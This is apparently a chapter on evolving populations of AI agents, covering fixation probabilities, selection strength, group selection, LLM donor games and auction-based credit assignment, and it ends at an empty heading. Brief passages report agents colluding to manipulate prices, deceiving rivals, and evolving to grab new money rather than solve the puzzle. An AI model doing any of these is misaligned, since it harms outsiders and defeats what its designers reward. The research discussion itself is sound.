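To derive the formula, suppose *i* agents carry the new strategy. The chance that this number rises by one is proportional to *ri*(*N* − *i*), and the chance that it falls by one is proportional to *i*(*N* − *i*). A rise is therefore always *r* times as likely as a fall. It follows that each additional carrier adds 1/*r* times as much to the chance of a takeover as the previous carrier did. The first carrier adds ρ, the next adds ρ/*r*, and so on. With *N* carriers the takeover is complete, so

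ρ(1 + 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + … + 1/*r*^(*N* − 1)) = 1

Summing the series gives the formula.

| Fitness of the new strategy | Chance of takeover, *N* = 20 | Chance of takeover, *N* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 0.0003% |

In a population of 20, a single copy of a strategy with a 10 per cent advantage fails to take over about nine times out of ten, and its chance of taking over is only about twice that of a neutral strategy. An operator can improve the odds by making several copies of a promising newcomer. Five copies with the same advantage have a 45 per cent chance of taking over.

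A larger population produces more new strategies, and harmful ones almost never take over in it, but a particular good strategy is no more likely to take over. As Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026) explain in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, a harmful strategy's chance of taking over falls exponentially with population size, while a beneficial strategy's chance levels off at 1 − 1/*r*.

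This difference can determine whether a population improves. Suppose mutations that lower fitness by 10 per cent are ten times as common as those that raise it by 10 per cent. In a population of 20, about 59 per cent of takeovers by these mutations are harmful, so fitness tends to fall. In a population of 100, practically all takeovers are beneficial. Selection can act reliably only on fitness differences larger than roughly 1/*N*. With 20 agents, a 1 per cent advantage raises the chance of takeover only from 5 to 5.5 per cent.

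Fitness in the formula is the rate of reproduction, so unreliable scores reduce the advantage of a better agent. Suppose each parent is the winner of a comparison between two randomly chosen agents. A newcomer that always wins leaves two copies on average while its strategy is rare. A newcomer that solves 60 per cent of tasks, in a population that solves 50 per cent, leaves 1.34 copies if each comparison tests both agents on ten tasks, and 1.85 if it tests them on 100.

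The chances in the table also depend on how turnover works. If a new generation replaces the whole population at once, and each agent's number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, a strategy with a 10 per cent advantage has about an 18 per cent chance of establishing itself in a large population. This is twice the figure for the Moran process, in which luck affects how long agents live as well as how often they reproduce.

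### Small and large worlds

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of scale. They simulated worlds in which agents had to find water, energy and biomass, the material needed for reproduction. The agents had small neural networks without memory, received no rewards and didn't learn. An agent with enough resources could copy itself, with small random changes to the network's weights. The largest worlds had more than a million cells and over 60,000 agents.

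In one set of experiments, each world consisted of water and a beach. Agents that wandered ashore often failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. As biomass left the water, the population there shrank. In some worlds, agents with a compass evolved to walk inland, collect the biomass and return, a behaviour that Bejjani and colleagues call "mining". They ran four simulations for each size of world.

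| Cells along each side | Initial population | Runs in which mining appeared | Runs in which the population died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In one of the smallest worlds, the population died out even though mining had appeared. Across 192 further runs with and without a compass, the extinction rate in worlds with 512 cells per side was about 4 per cent of the rate in worlds with 128. Agents without a compass hardly ever evolved mining, so a large population could not make up for the missing information.

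John (2026), in the Kempner Institute (Harvard) article *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, describes how useful behaviours appeared in small worlds and then disappeared because of early accidents or mutations that were harmful in the long run, whereas large populations had time to recover. The study measured the appearance of mining and the extinction of whole populations, but not how often surviving populations lost the behaviour. An operator who replaces every lost agent prevents extinction, so the results don't give a minimum size for managed populations.

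The starting number of agents made little difference to selection, which depends on how many agents a population maintains. In worlds with 256 cells per side, populations starting with 128 agents evolved mining as often as those starting with 8,192, because they all grew or shrank to a similar size within 50,000 steps. More plentiful resources did help, because they supported more agents throughout the run.

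### Selection strength and variety

Stronger selection spreads good strategies faster but removes variety faster. If an experimenter chooses parents by tournaments of *t* agents, a newcomer lacks the best strategy only if all *t* agents in its tournament lacked it, so the share of agents without that strategy changes from *y* to *y*^*t* in one generation. Suppose one agent in a population of 200 has the best strategy, tests are perfectly reliable and copying is exact. If the strategy survives its first few generations, tournaments of two take about ten generations to bring it to 99 per cent of the population. Tournaments of 20 bring it to about 87 per cent in two generations.

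If scores are mostly luck, selection reduces the population's variety and does little to improve the agents. One measure of variety is the chance that two agents picked at random have different strategies. When all agents in a population of 20 are equally likely to be parents, this chance falls by 5 per cent per generation and halves in about 14 generations. If only the five agents with the best scores reproduce, and those scores are pure luck, it falls by 20 per cent per generation and halves in about three. An experimenter with unreliable scores should therefore select weakly or test more before selecting.

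Another option is to let every agent that meets a minimum standard reproduce. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023), simulated agents reproduced if they kept their energy above a threshold for long enough. Some agents travelled widely and ate what they came across, while others stayed near a patch of food and let it regrow, and both strategies persisted. In a related earlier simulation that selected by fitness, one strategy took over. But the two simulations differed in other ways too, and Hamon and colleagues' agents had memory, so some could adapt during their lives. Three of Hamon and colleagues' five populations collapsed.

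### Partly separate subpopulations

Dividing a population into groups that occasionally exchange agents, often called islands, can also preserve variety. Each group may settle on a different strategy, and migrants can later carry the better ones to other groups. However, a worse strategy is more likely to take over a small group than a large one. In five groups of 20, a strategy with a fitness of 0.9 has a 1.5 per cent chance of taking over the group in which it arises, but it would almost never take over a single population of 100. Without migration, the group would then keep the worse strategy until a new mutation displaced it.

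Bejjani and colleagues tested the effect of completely separating populations by comparing four worlds with 512 cells per side, 16 with 256 and 64 with 128. Each set of worlds had the same total area and the same total number of agents at the start. Agents with a compass evolved mining in all of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but much less reliably in the small ones, where many populations died out.

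Large worlds may offer the advantages of both size and partial separation. Bejjani and colleagues point out that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, which gives other strategies more time to develop. For example, populations with the simplest neural networks all died out in worlds with 256 cells per side but consistently evolved mining in worlds with 512.

The pattern of contact between agents can also change a strategy's chance of taking over. Biologists call a pattern an *amplifier* if it gives beneficial strategies a better chance than a fully mixed population does. *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* (2019) reports that whether a pattern is an amplifier can depend on the order of birth and death. Amplifiers exist when an agent reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a neighbour. When an agent dies first and its neighbours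 compete to fill the gap, most small patterns have the opposite effect. An operator therefore can't count on a particular pattern to strengthen selection.

### Removing the worst or the oldest

Removing the agents with the lowest scores protects good strategies, but also agents that scored well by luck. Removing the oldest agents limits every agent's life, so a strategy can last only if the agents that inherit it also score well.

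Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) tested this idea, which they called ageing evolution, in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. They evolved designs for neural networks that recognise images. Each new network inherited a design, usually with one change, but not its parent's trained weights. The method worked as follows:

1. Train 100 networks with random designs and record their accuracy.
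2. Draw 25 networks at random and choose the most accurate as the parent.
3. Change the parent's design slightly, train a new network with it and add this network to the population.
4. Remove the oldest network and go back to step 2.

In this scheme, the highest-scoring network becomes the parent in about 22 per cent of rounds and is removed after 100 rounds, so it has about 22 offspring. If networks stayed until higher-scoring ones replaced them, a very lucky network might have over 4,000 offspring in a search of 20,000 rounds.

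Real and colleagues compared ageing with the usual method of removing the worst network in each sample. In small experiments with five combinations of data and possible designs, ageing produced significantly higher accuracy in all but one, a set of very short runs. The researchers suggested that ageing favours designs that train well repeatedly over networks that were lucky once. To check whether this was plausible, they built an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noisy scores. Both methods did about equally well on easy versions, and ageing did better on harder ones.

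The search produced AmoebaNet-A, the first evolved image classifier to outperform designs by human experts. An enlarged version reached 83.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, a record at the time. Each main search trained 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors over about a week. Image classifiers have since improved, but limiting lifetimes remains a useful way to reduce the effect of luck.

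A strict age limit can also remove the best strategy before it has left an equally good successor. de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) examined this problem in *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*. They simulated modular robots and scored each one by how far it moved forward in 30 seconds. Each population had 200 robots and produced 200 offspring per generation. Under elitist replacement, the best 200 of the combined parents and offspring survived. Under generational replacement, the offspring replaced all the parents. They ran each condition 12 times.

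In the runs without learning, the robots' bodies and movements changed only through mutation. After 166 generations, the best scores found so far averaged 8.81 with elitism and 8.75 with generational replacement, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the end of the full runs of about 2,500 generations, elitism had produced better robots than generational replacement, but its populations had become much less varied.

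De Bruin and colleagues also gave some robots 30 trials each to improve their movements. Combined with generational replacement, this learning produced varied populations that performed almost as well as elitist ones. But it brought no significant improvement when the researchers compared runs with the same total number of trials.

These robots all moved over the same terrain, so luck probably affected their scores much less than it affected the accuracy of Real and colleagues' networks. This may be one reason keeping old, high-scoring robots worked well. When scores are unreliable, an operator can remove agents by age and keep a copy of the best strategy outside the population. The copy prevents the strategy from being permanently lost, and removal by age limits how many offspring a lucky agent can have.

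The rule for choosing which agent to remove can help a strategy spread even if it is no better than its rivals. Pecho and colleagues studied "replacers", whose offspring always replace an agent of another type if there is one. In a population of 20, a neutral replacer has about a 16 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 5 per cent for an ordinary neutral strategy. A rule that makes newcomers replace the agents least like themselves would help every strategy in this way, regardless of quality.

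### Short lives in a changing environment

In Suchorzewski and Korzeń's simulations, short lives helped a population keep up with change, but short-lived agents lost out to long-lived ones when the two shared a population. Herrera, Miller and Nishimura (2017) found the same pattern in *Altruistic Aging*, using a model in which whole populations could die out. Each agent inherited a maximum age and a number that determined how well it suited the environment. The ideal number rose by one in 2 per cent of time steps, and agents whose numbers were further from it were more likely to die. At birth, an agent's number had a 3 per cent chance of differing from its parent's by one.

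Populations crashed when the environment changed several times in quick succession. Those with shorter maximum ages were less likely to die out because they were more varied, and more of their members already suited the current environment or the next one. But when half of a population had a maximum age of 20 and the other half 1,000, the long-lived agents regularly took over.

The result changed when Herrera and colleagues divided the agents among 100 islands. If migration was slow enough, short-lived agents became more common overall, because islands of long-lived agents died out faster than their migrants could take over other islands. These benefits of a short life appeared only in a narrow range of conditions. In most simulations, populations either remained stable or died out quickly, however long the agents lived.

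In *A scenario for an evolutionary selection of ageing*, Roget, Macmurray and colleagues simulated direct competition between two types of organism and found that ageing agents could do well. In one type, the offspring of old parents faced a risk of death from birth, an extreme form of a pattern that biologists have observed in several species. With moderate competition and a mutation rate of 10 per cent, this type died out only 62 per cent as often as the other and made up 62 per cent of all individuals at the end. Without mutation, it had no advantage on either measure, which suggests that it benefited from producing new variants faster.

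In Herrera and colleagues' model, long-lived agents had more time to reproduce and no disadvantage to offset it. Roget and colleagues instead set the traits of their two types so that both populations initially grew at the same rate. Short-lived agents can therefore compete directly with long-lived ones if something else, such as higher fertility, makes up for their shorter time to reproduce.

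## Selecting agents whose success depends on one another

In most of the calculations so far, an agent's success rate depended only on its strategy. But when agents trade, compete or share a resource, it also depends on the other agents' strategies. Selection can then make the whole population worse off.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

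Suppose the members of a large population have fixed strategies, play against random opponents and leave offspring in proportion to their points. If 90 per cent are cooperators, a cooperator earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points on average, and a defector earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Defectors therefore leave more offspring, and their share grows. The population's mean score is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. More generally, if *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 3*x*, a defector earns 1 + 4*x*, and the mean is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which falls towards 1 as cooperators disappear.

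| Generation | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's points | Defector's points | Mean points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 5 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 7 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Defectors outscore cooperators in every generation, but by the seventh they earn less than cooperators did in the first. The Price equation splits the change in average score into two parts. In the first round, selection raises the average by 0.112 points, which is the variance of the points divided by their mean. But both types then meet fewer cooperators and earn less than their parents did, which lowers the average by 0.187 points. An operator who only compares agents with their current rivals could miss the decline in the average.

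### Strategies that resist replacement

An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that no rare alternative can replace once nearly everyone follows it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973. Let *E*(*S*, *T*) be the average payoff to an agent with strategy *S* when it plays against strategy *T*. Then *S* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *T*, either

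- *E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*T*, *S*), so newcomers do worse against the common strategy, which they meet nearly all the time; or
- *E*(*S*, *S*) = *E*(*T*, *S*) and *E*(*S*, *T*) > *E*(*T*, *T*), so newcomers do equally well against the common strategy but worse when they meet one another.

Defection is stable in the prisoner's dilemma because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while they earn 1. Cooperators earn 3 each when everyone cooperates, but cooperation is unstable because a lone defector among them earns 5. A stable strategy can therefore be worse for the population than an unstable one.

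Cooperation can last longer if the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds, and some agents play tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat agent, the defector earns 14 and the other earns 9. Tit for tat spreads if it starts with more than 1/17 of the population (about 6 per cent) and dies out if it starts with less, so two populations with the same rules can end up in opposite states.

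Even tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable. Agents that always cooperate do just as well in a population of tit-for-tat players, so they can become common by drift, and defectors can then exploit them.

### Selection within and between groups

Cooperators can also do well if they live in separate groups. Defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, but groups with many cooperators earn more in total. The Price equation can measure both effects. Suppose groups are equally large and copying is exact, and let *z* be 1 for cooperators and 0 for defectors, so that the average of *z* is the share of cooperators. Treating each group as a parent, with average fitness *W* and average trait *Z*, gives

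Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*)/*w̄* + E(*W*Δ*Z*)/*w̄*

Here Δ*Z* is the change in the share of cooperators within a group. Applying the Price equation again inside the group shows that *W*Δ*Z* equals the covariance between fitness and the trait among its members, Cov_g(*w*, *z*). Therefore

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*)/*w̄* + E(Cov_g(*w*, *z*))/*w̄*

The first term is selection between groups, and the second is selection within them. Cooperation spreads if the positive term is larger in magnitude than the negative one.

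Suppose two large groups, one with 90 per cent cooperators and the other with 10 per cent, play the prisoner's dilemma only among their own members. Their mean earnings are 2.89 and 1.29. The covariance between cooperation and earnings is 0.32 between groups and averages −0.135 within them. Dividing the sum of these by the overall mean earnings of 2.09 gives a gain of 0.089, so the overall share of cooperators rises from 50 to 59 per cent. The share falls within each group, from 90 to 84 per cent in one and from 10 to 2 per cent in the other, so the overall rise occurs only because the more cooperative group grows faster.

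If the groups instead start with 60 and 40 per cent cooperators, the two covariances are 0.02 and −0.36, and the overall share of cooperators falls to 35 per cent. With two equal groups and half cooperators overall, the share of cooperators grows only if the groups are at least as different as 83 and 17 per cent.

The gain is also temporary unless something keeps creating differences between groups. In the 90 and 10 per cent example, the overall share of cooperators peaks at 64 per cent in the third generation and is below half by the fifth, because defectors take over the larger group from within. An operator can renew the differences by founding each new group from a single parent. If a group's members are identical, the within-group selection term is zero. It is also zero under *group selection*, in which the operator keeps or rejects whole groups and lets every member of a chosen group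 leave equally many offspring.

### Choosing hens by the performance of their cage

Hens that share a cage can injure or kill one another by pecking, so farmers often trim the hens' beaks. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) tried to breed hens that could live together safely. The experiment began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed the offspring of each father together in one cage and selected or rejected each family as a group.

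| Measure over a year in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed, including hens that died | 91 | 237 |

Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer, because survival time doubled while the laying rate rose by about 30 per cent. By the sixth generation, mortality was similar to the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens that lived alone. Muir concluded that trimming the beaks of the selected hens would not reduce deaths further.

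Survival improved surprisingly quickly, with most of the gain made by the third generation. Better conditions could explain part of this gain, because Muir kept the unselected line in single cages and so did not measure each year how unselected hens survived in shared ones. Housing different stocks in both kinds of cage at the same time avoids this problem. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, used this design to compare the behaviour of the selected hens, their unselected relatives and a commercial strain.

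Choosing the best individual layers could lower a cage's total egg production. Suppose an aggressive hen in a cage of twelve lays 20 more eggs a year than each hen would in a peaceful cage, but causes each of its eleven cage mates to lay 10 fewer. The hen has the best record in the cage, although the cage as a whole produces 90 fewer eggs. A breeder who selects individuals would breed from this hen, while one who selects whole cages would take the loss into account. Testing each hen alone in a cage would not help, because it would not show how the hen affects others.

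Muir's method was more effective because the hens in each cage had the same father. They tended to inherit similar traits, so differences between cages reflected differences between families. If Muir had put unrelated hens together at random, most cages would have contained a similar mix of aggressive and peaceful birds.

### Teams of clones and mixed teams

*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared these choices in simulated robots. Each robot had a small neural network that it could not change. Teams of ten had three minutes to push tokens to one side of an arena. Some teams were made up of clones, and others of robots with different genomes. The researchers selected parents either by each robot's own score or by the team's total. They ran each combination 20 times, with 100 teams and 300 generations per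 run.

| Task | Reward | Best teams |
|---|---|---|
| Small tokens, which one robot can move | 1 point to the robot that delivers the token | Mixed, with selection by individual score |
| Large tokens, which need at least two robots | 1 point to every team member | Clones |
| Both kinds of token | As above for each kind | Clones |

Mixed teams did better on small tokens because ten different robots test ten strategies, while ten clones test only one. This advantage disappeared when Waibel and colleagues gave both kinds of team the same number of strategies and tested each strategy the same number of times. On large tokens, the best clone teams scored up to 70 per cent higher than mixed ones. Selecting individuals or teams made no significant difference for clones, because all the robots in a clone team have the same genome.

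Mixed teams selected by their total score did worst on the task with small tokens. A team's score is an unreliable measure of any one robot, because a good robot can have bad teammates and vice versa. If ten robots join a team at random and their contributions add up independently, each robot accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the team's score.

Another experiment shows that the division of rewards matters when teams are mixed and selection acts on individuals. For 300 generations, the two robots that moved a large token got 5 points each, and the teams mostly collected large tokens. Waibel and colleagues then divided the same 10 points equally among all ten team members. Robots that ignored large tokens now received the same share as those that moved them, and could collect small tokens for themselves. By generation 500, the teams mostly collected small tokens and their total score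 had fallen.

Waibel and colleagues recommend teams of clones when it is hard to tell how much cooperation a task needs. However, their tasks did not require robots to specialise, and they did not test teams of partly related robots, which would resemble Muir's families of hens.

### The donor game

The game of repeated donations mentioned earlier, called a donor game, comes from Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. They used language models that are now outdated. The game worked as follows:

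1. Twelve agents, all using the same model, read the rules and each write a strategy. They know that their goal is to maximise their resources and that the best half will survive.
2. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair can give units to the other, who receives twice as many. The agents then swap between giving and receiving in the next round.
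3. Donors see what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on, up to three rounds back. The same two agents never meet again.
4. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and modify this advice to write their own. The process runs for ten generations.

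If everyone gave away everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units. An agent can do better in the short run by keeping its units, so cooperation depends on giving less to ungenerous agents. In a simple model of such games, this policy resists defectors if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation, *b* is the benefit of a gift and *c* is its cost. Since gifts double in value here, *q* would have to exceed one half. Even then, agents that give to everyone can spread alongside the selective donors, and defectors can exploit these indiscriminate givers.

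Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models. Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined slightly in all five GPT-4o runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave mixed results, with several promising rises followed by a collapse. When donors could spend some of their own resources to punish others by taking resources from them, Claude agents did better on average. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

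Cooperation also failed in two of Claude's five runs. Those two began with average donations of 44 and 47 per cent, while the successful runs began with 50, 53 and 54 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, similar to the threshold for tit for tat. The evidence is weak, because the three successful runs would have the three highest starting points by chance one time in ten.

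The rise in donations also does not prove that selection favoured generosity. Survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six generations of the best Claude run and in two of the best GPT-4o run. However, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This mutation bias could change donations even if survival were random. To rule this out, Vallinder and Hughes would have needed to compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. Pilgrim and colleagues later added a neutral condition to their market experiment for this reason.

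### Hundreds of agents that imitate success

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger populations. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to design strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude and then turn them into code. This produced 9,216 fixed programs, which could react to earlier moves but not rewrite themselves. Players knew only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The programs played 20 rounds of three games:

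- In the *public goods game*, contributors each pay one unit. The total doubles, and everyone gets an equal share.
- In the *collective risk game*, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes, and non-contributors also keep the unit they would have paid.
- In the *common pool game*, players harvest a shared resource lightly or heavily. If all of them harvest heavily when the stock is full, it never recovers.

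Each of 512 simulated users chose a model and an attitude. The users played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared scores with another chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude, but not their exact program. Small random changes acted as mutation. Imitation was only weakly selective, because the chance of copying was 50 per cent when scores were equal and rose to only 73 per cent at the largest possible difference.

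The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
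| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated in large groups, and welfare was low in all three games. The 23 per cent in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24 per cent that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed.

Group size matters partly because contributors lose more in larger groups. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up one unit and gets back 2/*n* in a group of *n*, so the net loss is 0.50 units in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, since some small groups consist entirely of collective users by chance. But for unconditional strategies in a single round, selection between random groups of four is only a third as strong as selection within them. The programs' ability to respond to earlier rounds probably helped too.

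The share of collective users was also an imperfect guide to welfare. When Willis and colleagues strengthened selection, welfare in small groups playing the common pool game rose even though collective users became rarer. Welfare rose because more users copied Gemini, whose selfish programs shared the resource fairly well in small groups. Quadrupling the number of games per generation hardly changed any of the results. The study doesn't predict how real users would behave, because they may prefer a particular model or find it inconvenient to switch.

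### Agents that do well alone and worse together

Group performance can fall even if no agent exploits another. In *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents* (Takata, Tang and colleagues, 2026), agents evolved to follow chemical trails (chemotaxis). The researchers scored each agent alone, but also examined how clones of the evolved agents behaved together. Group performance fell in later generations although individual performance stayed high.

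In an earlier version of the work, *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (Takata, Maruyama and colleagues, 2024), agents with fixed neural networks evolved for 2,000 generations and were scored by the amount of chemical they collected. Every ten generations, the researchers made 1,024 copies of the best agent and put them in a world where the only chemicals came from the agents themselves. In a representative run, single agents were close to their best by generation 500. Groups also collected the most around then, when agents clustered and mostly stayed still. Later clusters were larger and kept moving, and the amount collected fell to about its level at generation 100.

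In Takata and colleagues' 2024 measurements, a weaker link between what agents sensed and how they moved tended to go with better group performance (an average correlation of −0.41 across ten runs). In the representative run, the link was weakest when the group did best. These results are evidence against their explanation that the decline came from a weaker link.

Takata and colleagues also suggest that the networks may have drifted, which fits the design better. Many networks can be equally good when tested alone but behave differently in a crowd. Selection on individual scores doesn't favor any of these networks over the others, so group performance can get worse by chance. Regular tests with copies would reveal the problem, but correcting it would require selecting on the results of those tests.

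### Rewarding individuals, groups or both

A designer can score agents by their own results, by their group's results or by a mixture. For example, the score could be

(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × group's average payoff

where λ is the weight on the group. In one round of the public goods game, contributing changes an agent's own payoff by 2/*n* − 1 and the group's average by 1/*n*. If groups form at random in a large population, contributing raises the expected score only if λ is greater than (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1). This is 67 per cent for groups of 4 and 98.4 per cent for groups of 64.

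| Score used for selection | Effect of contributing, groups of 4 | Effect of contributing, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −0.50 | −0.97 |
| Equal mixture | −0.13 | −0.48 |
| Group's average payoff | +0.25 | +0.02 |

Selecting on individual scores improves the population fastest if agents don't affect one another, but it also favors free riders the most when they do. An equal mixture of individual and group scores reduces the free riders' advantage in this game without removing it. Scoring only the group makes contributing worthwhile, but selection becomes slow because each agent has little effect on the score. If the other members' choices vary at random, distinguishing contributors from free riders takes about 21 times as many games per agent in groups of 64 as in groups of 4. Until then, free riders in groups that happen to score well also get copied.

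Groups of clones avoid free riding because every agent that benefits from a contribution also makes one. In the public goods game, a strategy of contributing therefore gains a full unit per agent, whatever the size of the group. The drawback is that a group of 64 tests only one strategy instead of 64, and clones may be unsuitable for a task that needs several specialists. Groups of relatives are a compromise because they keep some variety within each group while still making groups differ. A designer who can measure what each agent contributes can instead reward agents individually, for example through an auction that divides the credit.

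Rewarding cooperation within a group can also harm outsiders. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents that represent competing firms and cooperate by manipulating prices. Competition between groups can favour agents that deceive rivals, so a designer has to decide whose losses count in the score.

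## Rewarding agents that each do part of a task

When agents work one after another, the final score does not show which of them to copy. Suppose a planner breaks a problem into steps, a solver carries them out, and a checker reviews the result and submits an answer. If the answer is wrong, any of the three may be at fault. Rewarding all three equally favors a careless planner whenever the others fix its mistakes, while rewarding only the checker gives the planner nothing. Computer scientists call this the *credit assignment problem*.

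### The bucket brigade

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) proposes solving the problem with a market. The agents are simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a "strength" that works like money. Rules whose conditions are met bid a fraction of their strength, and the highest bidders act. Each pays its bid to the rules whose earlier actions met its condition, then collects payment from the rules that act next. Rules that are active when a reward arrives share it. Because each rule pays only the rules just before it, the system doesn't need a record of the whole sequence.

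Credit travels backwards slowly. After the first success, only the last rule gains strength. It then bids more the next time, so the rule before it receives more. Credit takes about *n* repetitions to reach a rule that acts *n* steps before the reward, and short-lived agents may be gone by then. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout the sequence and so can pass credit to the first rule as early as the second repetition.

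### A chain of three agents

If agents' bids are fixed, all of them are paid the first time. Suppose the planner bids 2, the solver 5 and the checker 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner acts first, so the 2 it pays leaves the market.

| Agent | Pays | Receives after a success | Profit after a success | Profit after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 from the solver | +3 | +3 |
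| Solver | 5 | 8 from the checker | +3 | +3 |
| Checker | 8 | 10 as the reward | +2 | −8 |

The checker takes the whole loss when the team fails. On average, it breaks even if the team succeeds 80 per cent of the time, gains 1 unit per task at 90 per cent, and loses 1 unit per task at 70 per cent.

If a careless solver cuts the success rate to 40 per cent, the checker earns 4 units per task on average but still pays 8, so it soon goes bankrupt. A new checker can survive only if it bids less than 4. If it bids 3.5, the solver pays 5 for work that it sells for 3.5, and goes bankrupt next. The market therefore removes the careless solver, but only after removing a checker that was not at fault. A checker that recognises bad work and refuses to buy it would avoid this, because the careless solver would pay 5 and receive nothing.

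### The Hayek machine

*Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) described a stricter market called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices coordinate people who each know only a small part of the whole. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) developed it further. Its agents are small computer programs that start as random code. Each agent estimates the value of the situation its actions would produce, and bids that amount or all its wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner and becomes the sole owner of the task until the next auction. Rich agents create mutated offspring and give them some of their own money to start with. Agents disappear when their wealth falls below the amount they started with.

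Baum and Durdanovic tested the system on a puzzle that requires copying a stack of coloured blocks, with a reward only for a complete copy. The best run solved almost 90 per cent of problems with 200 blocks, using chains of hundreds of agents. Ordinary genetic programming, which evolves one program for the whole task, solved 70 per cent of three-block problems and 30 per cent of four-block problems in its best run. Both methods used the same programming language, so the difference in results is good evidence that dividing the credit helped. However, the 200-block result depended on a built-in function that counts correctly placed blocks, and without it the system managed about 50 blocks.

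Two conditions proved essential. First, only the owner may act, sell the task or collect the reward. Holland's rules share rewards, so a rule can profit just by being active at the right moment. When Baum and Durdanovic let lower bidders sometimes win auctions, which takes the task from an owner willing to pay more, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks. Second, whatever one agent pays, another must receive. When new money entered the market, agents evolved to collect it and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. A high tax also ruined the market, leaving essentially random agents.

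### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, applied the idea to language models. All agents use the same frozen model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. One part of an agent's prompt says when it should wake up, and another says what it should do. Training works as follows:

1. Every agent looks at the current state of the task and decides whether to wake up.
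2. The highest bidder among the agents that wake up pays its bid to the previous winner and acts. This repeats until the task ends.
3. The last agent to act receives the reward.
4. If any agents have gone bankrupt, the system removes them, restores the wealth that the others had before the task, and tries again, up to a set limit.
5. From time to time, every agent pays rent, which also bankrupts agents that rarely act.
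6. A language model writes prompts for new agents. It either mutates the prompt of the richest agent or amends the prompt of a failed one to correct what went wrong.

A newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals in the first auction it enters, so it always gets at least one trial. Its bid then stays fixed for life. After training, the researchers freeze the population and use the auctions only to decide which agent acts.

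### Average and best results

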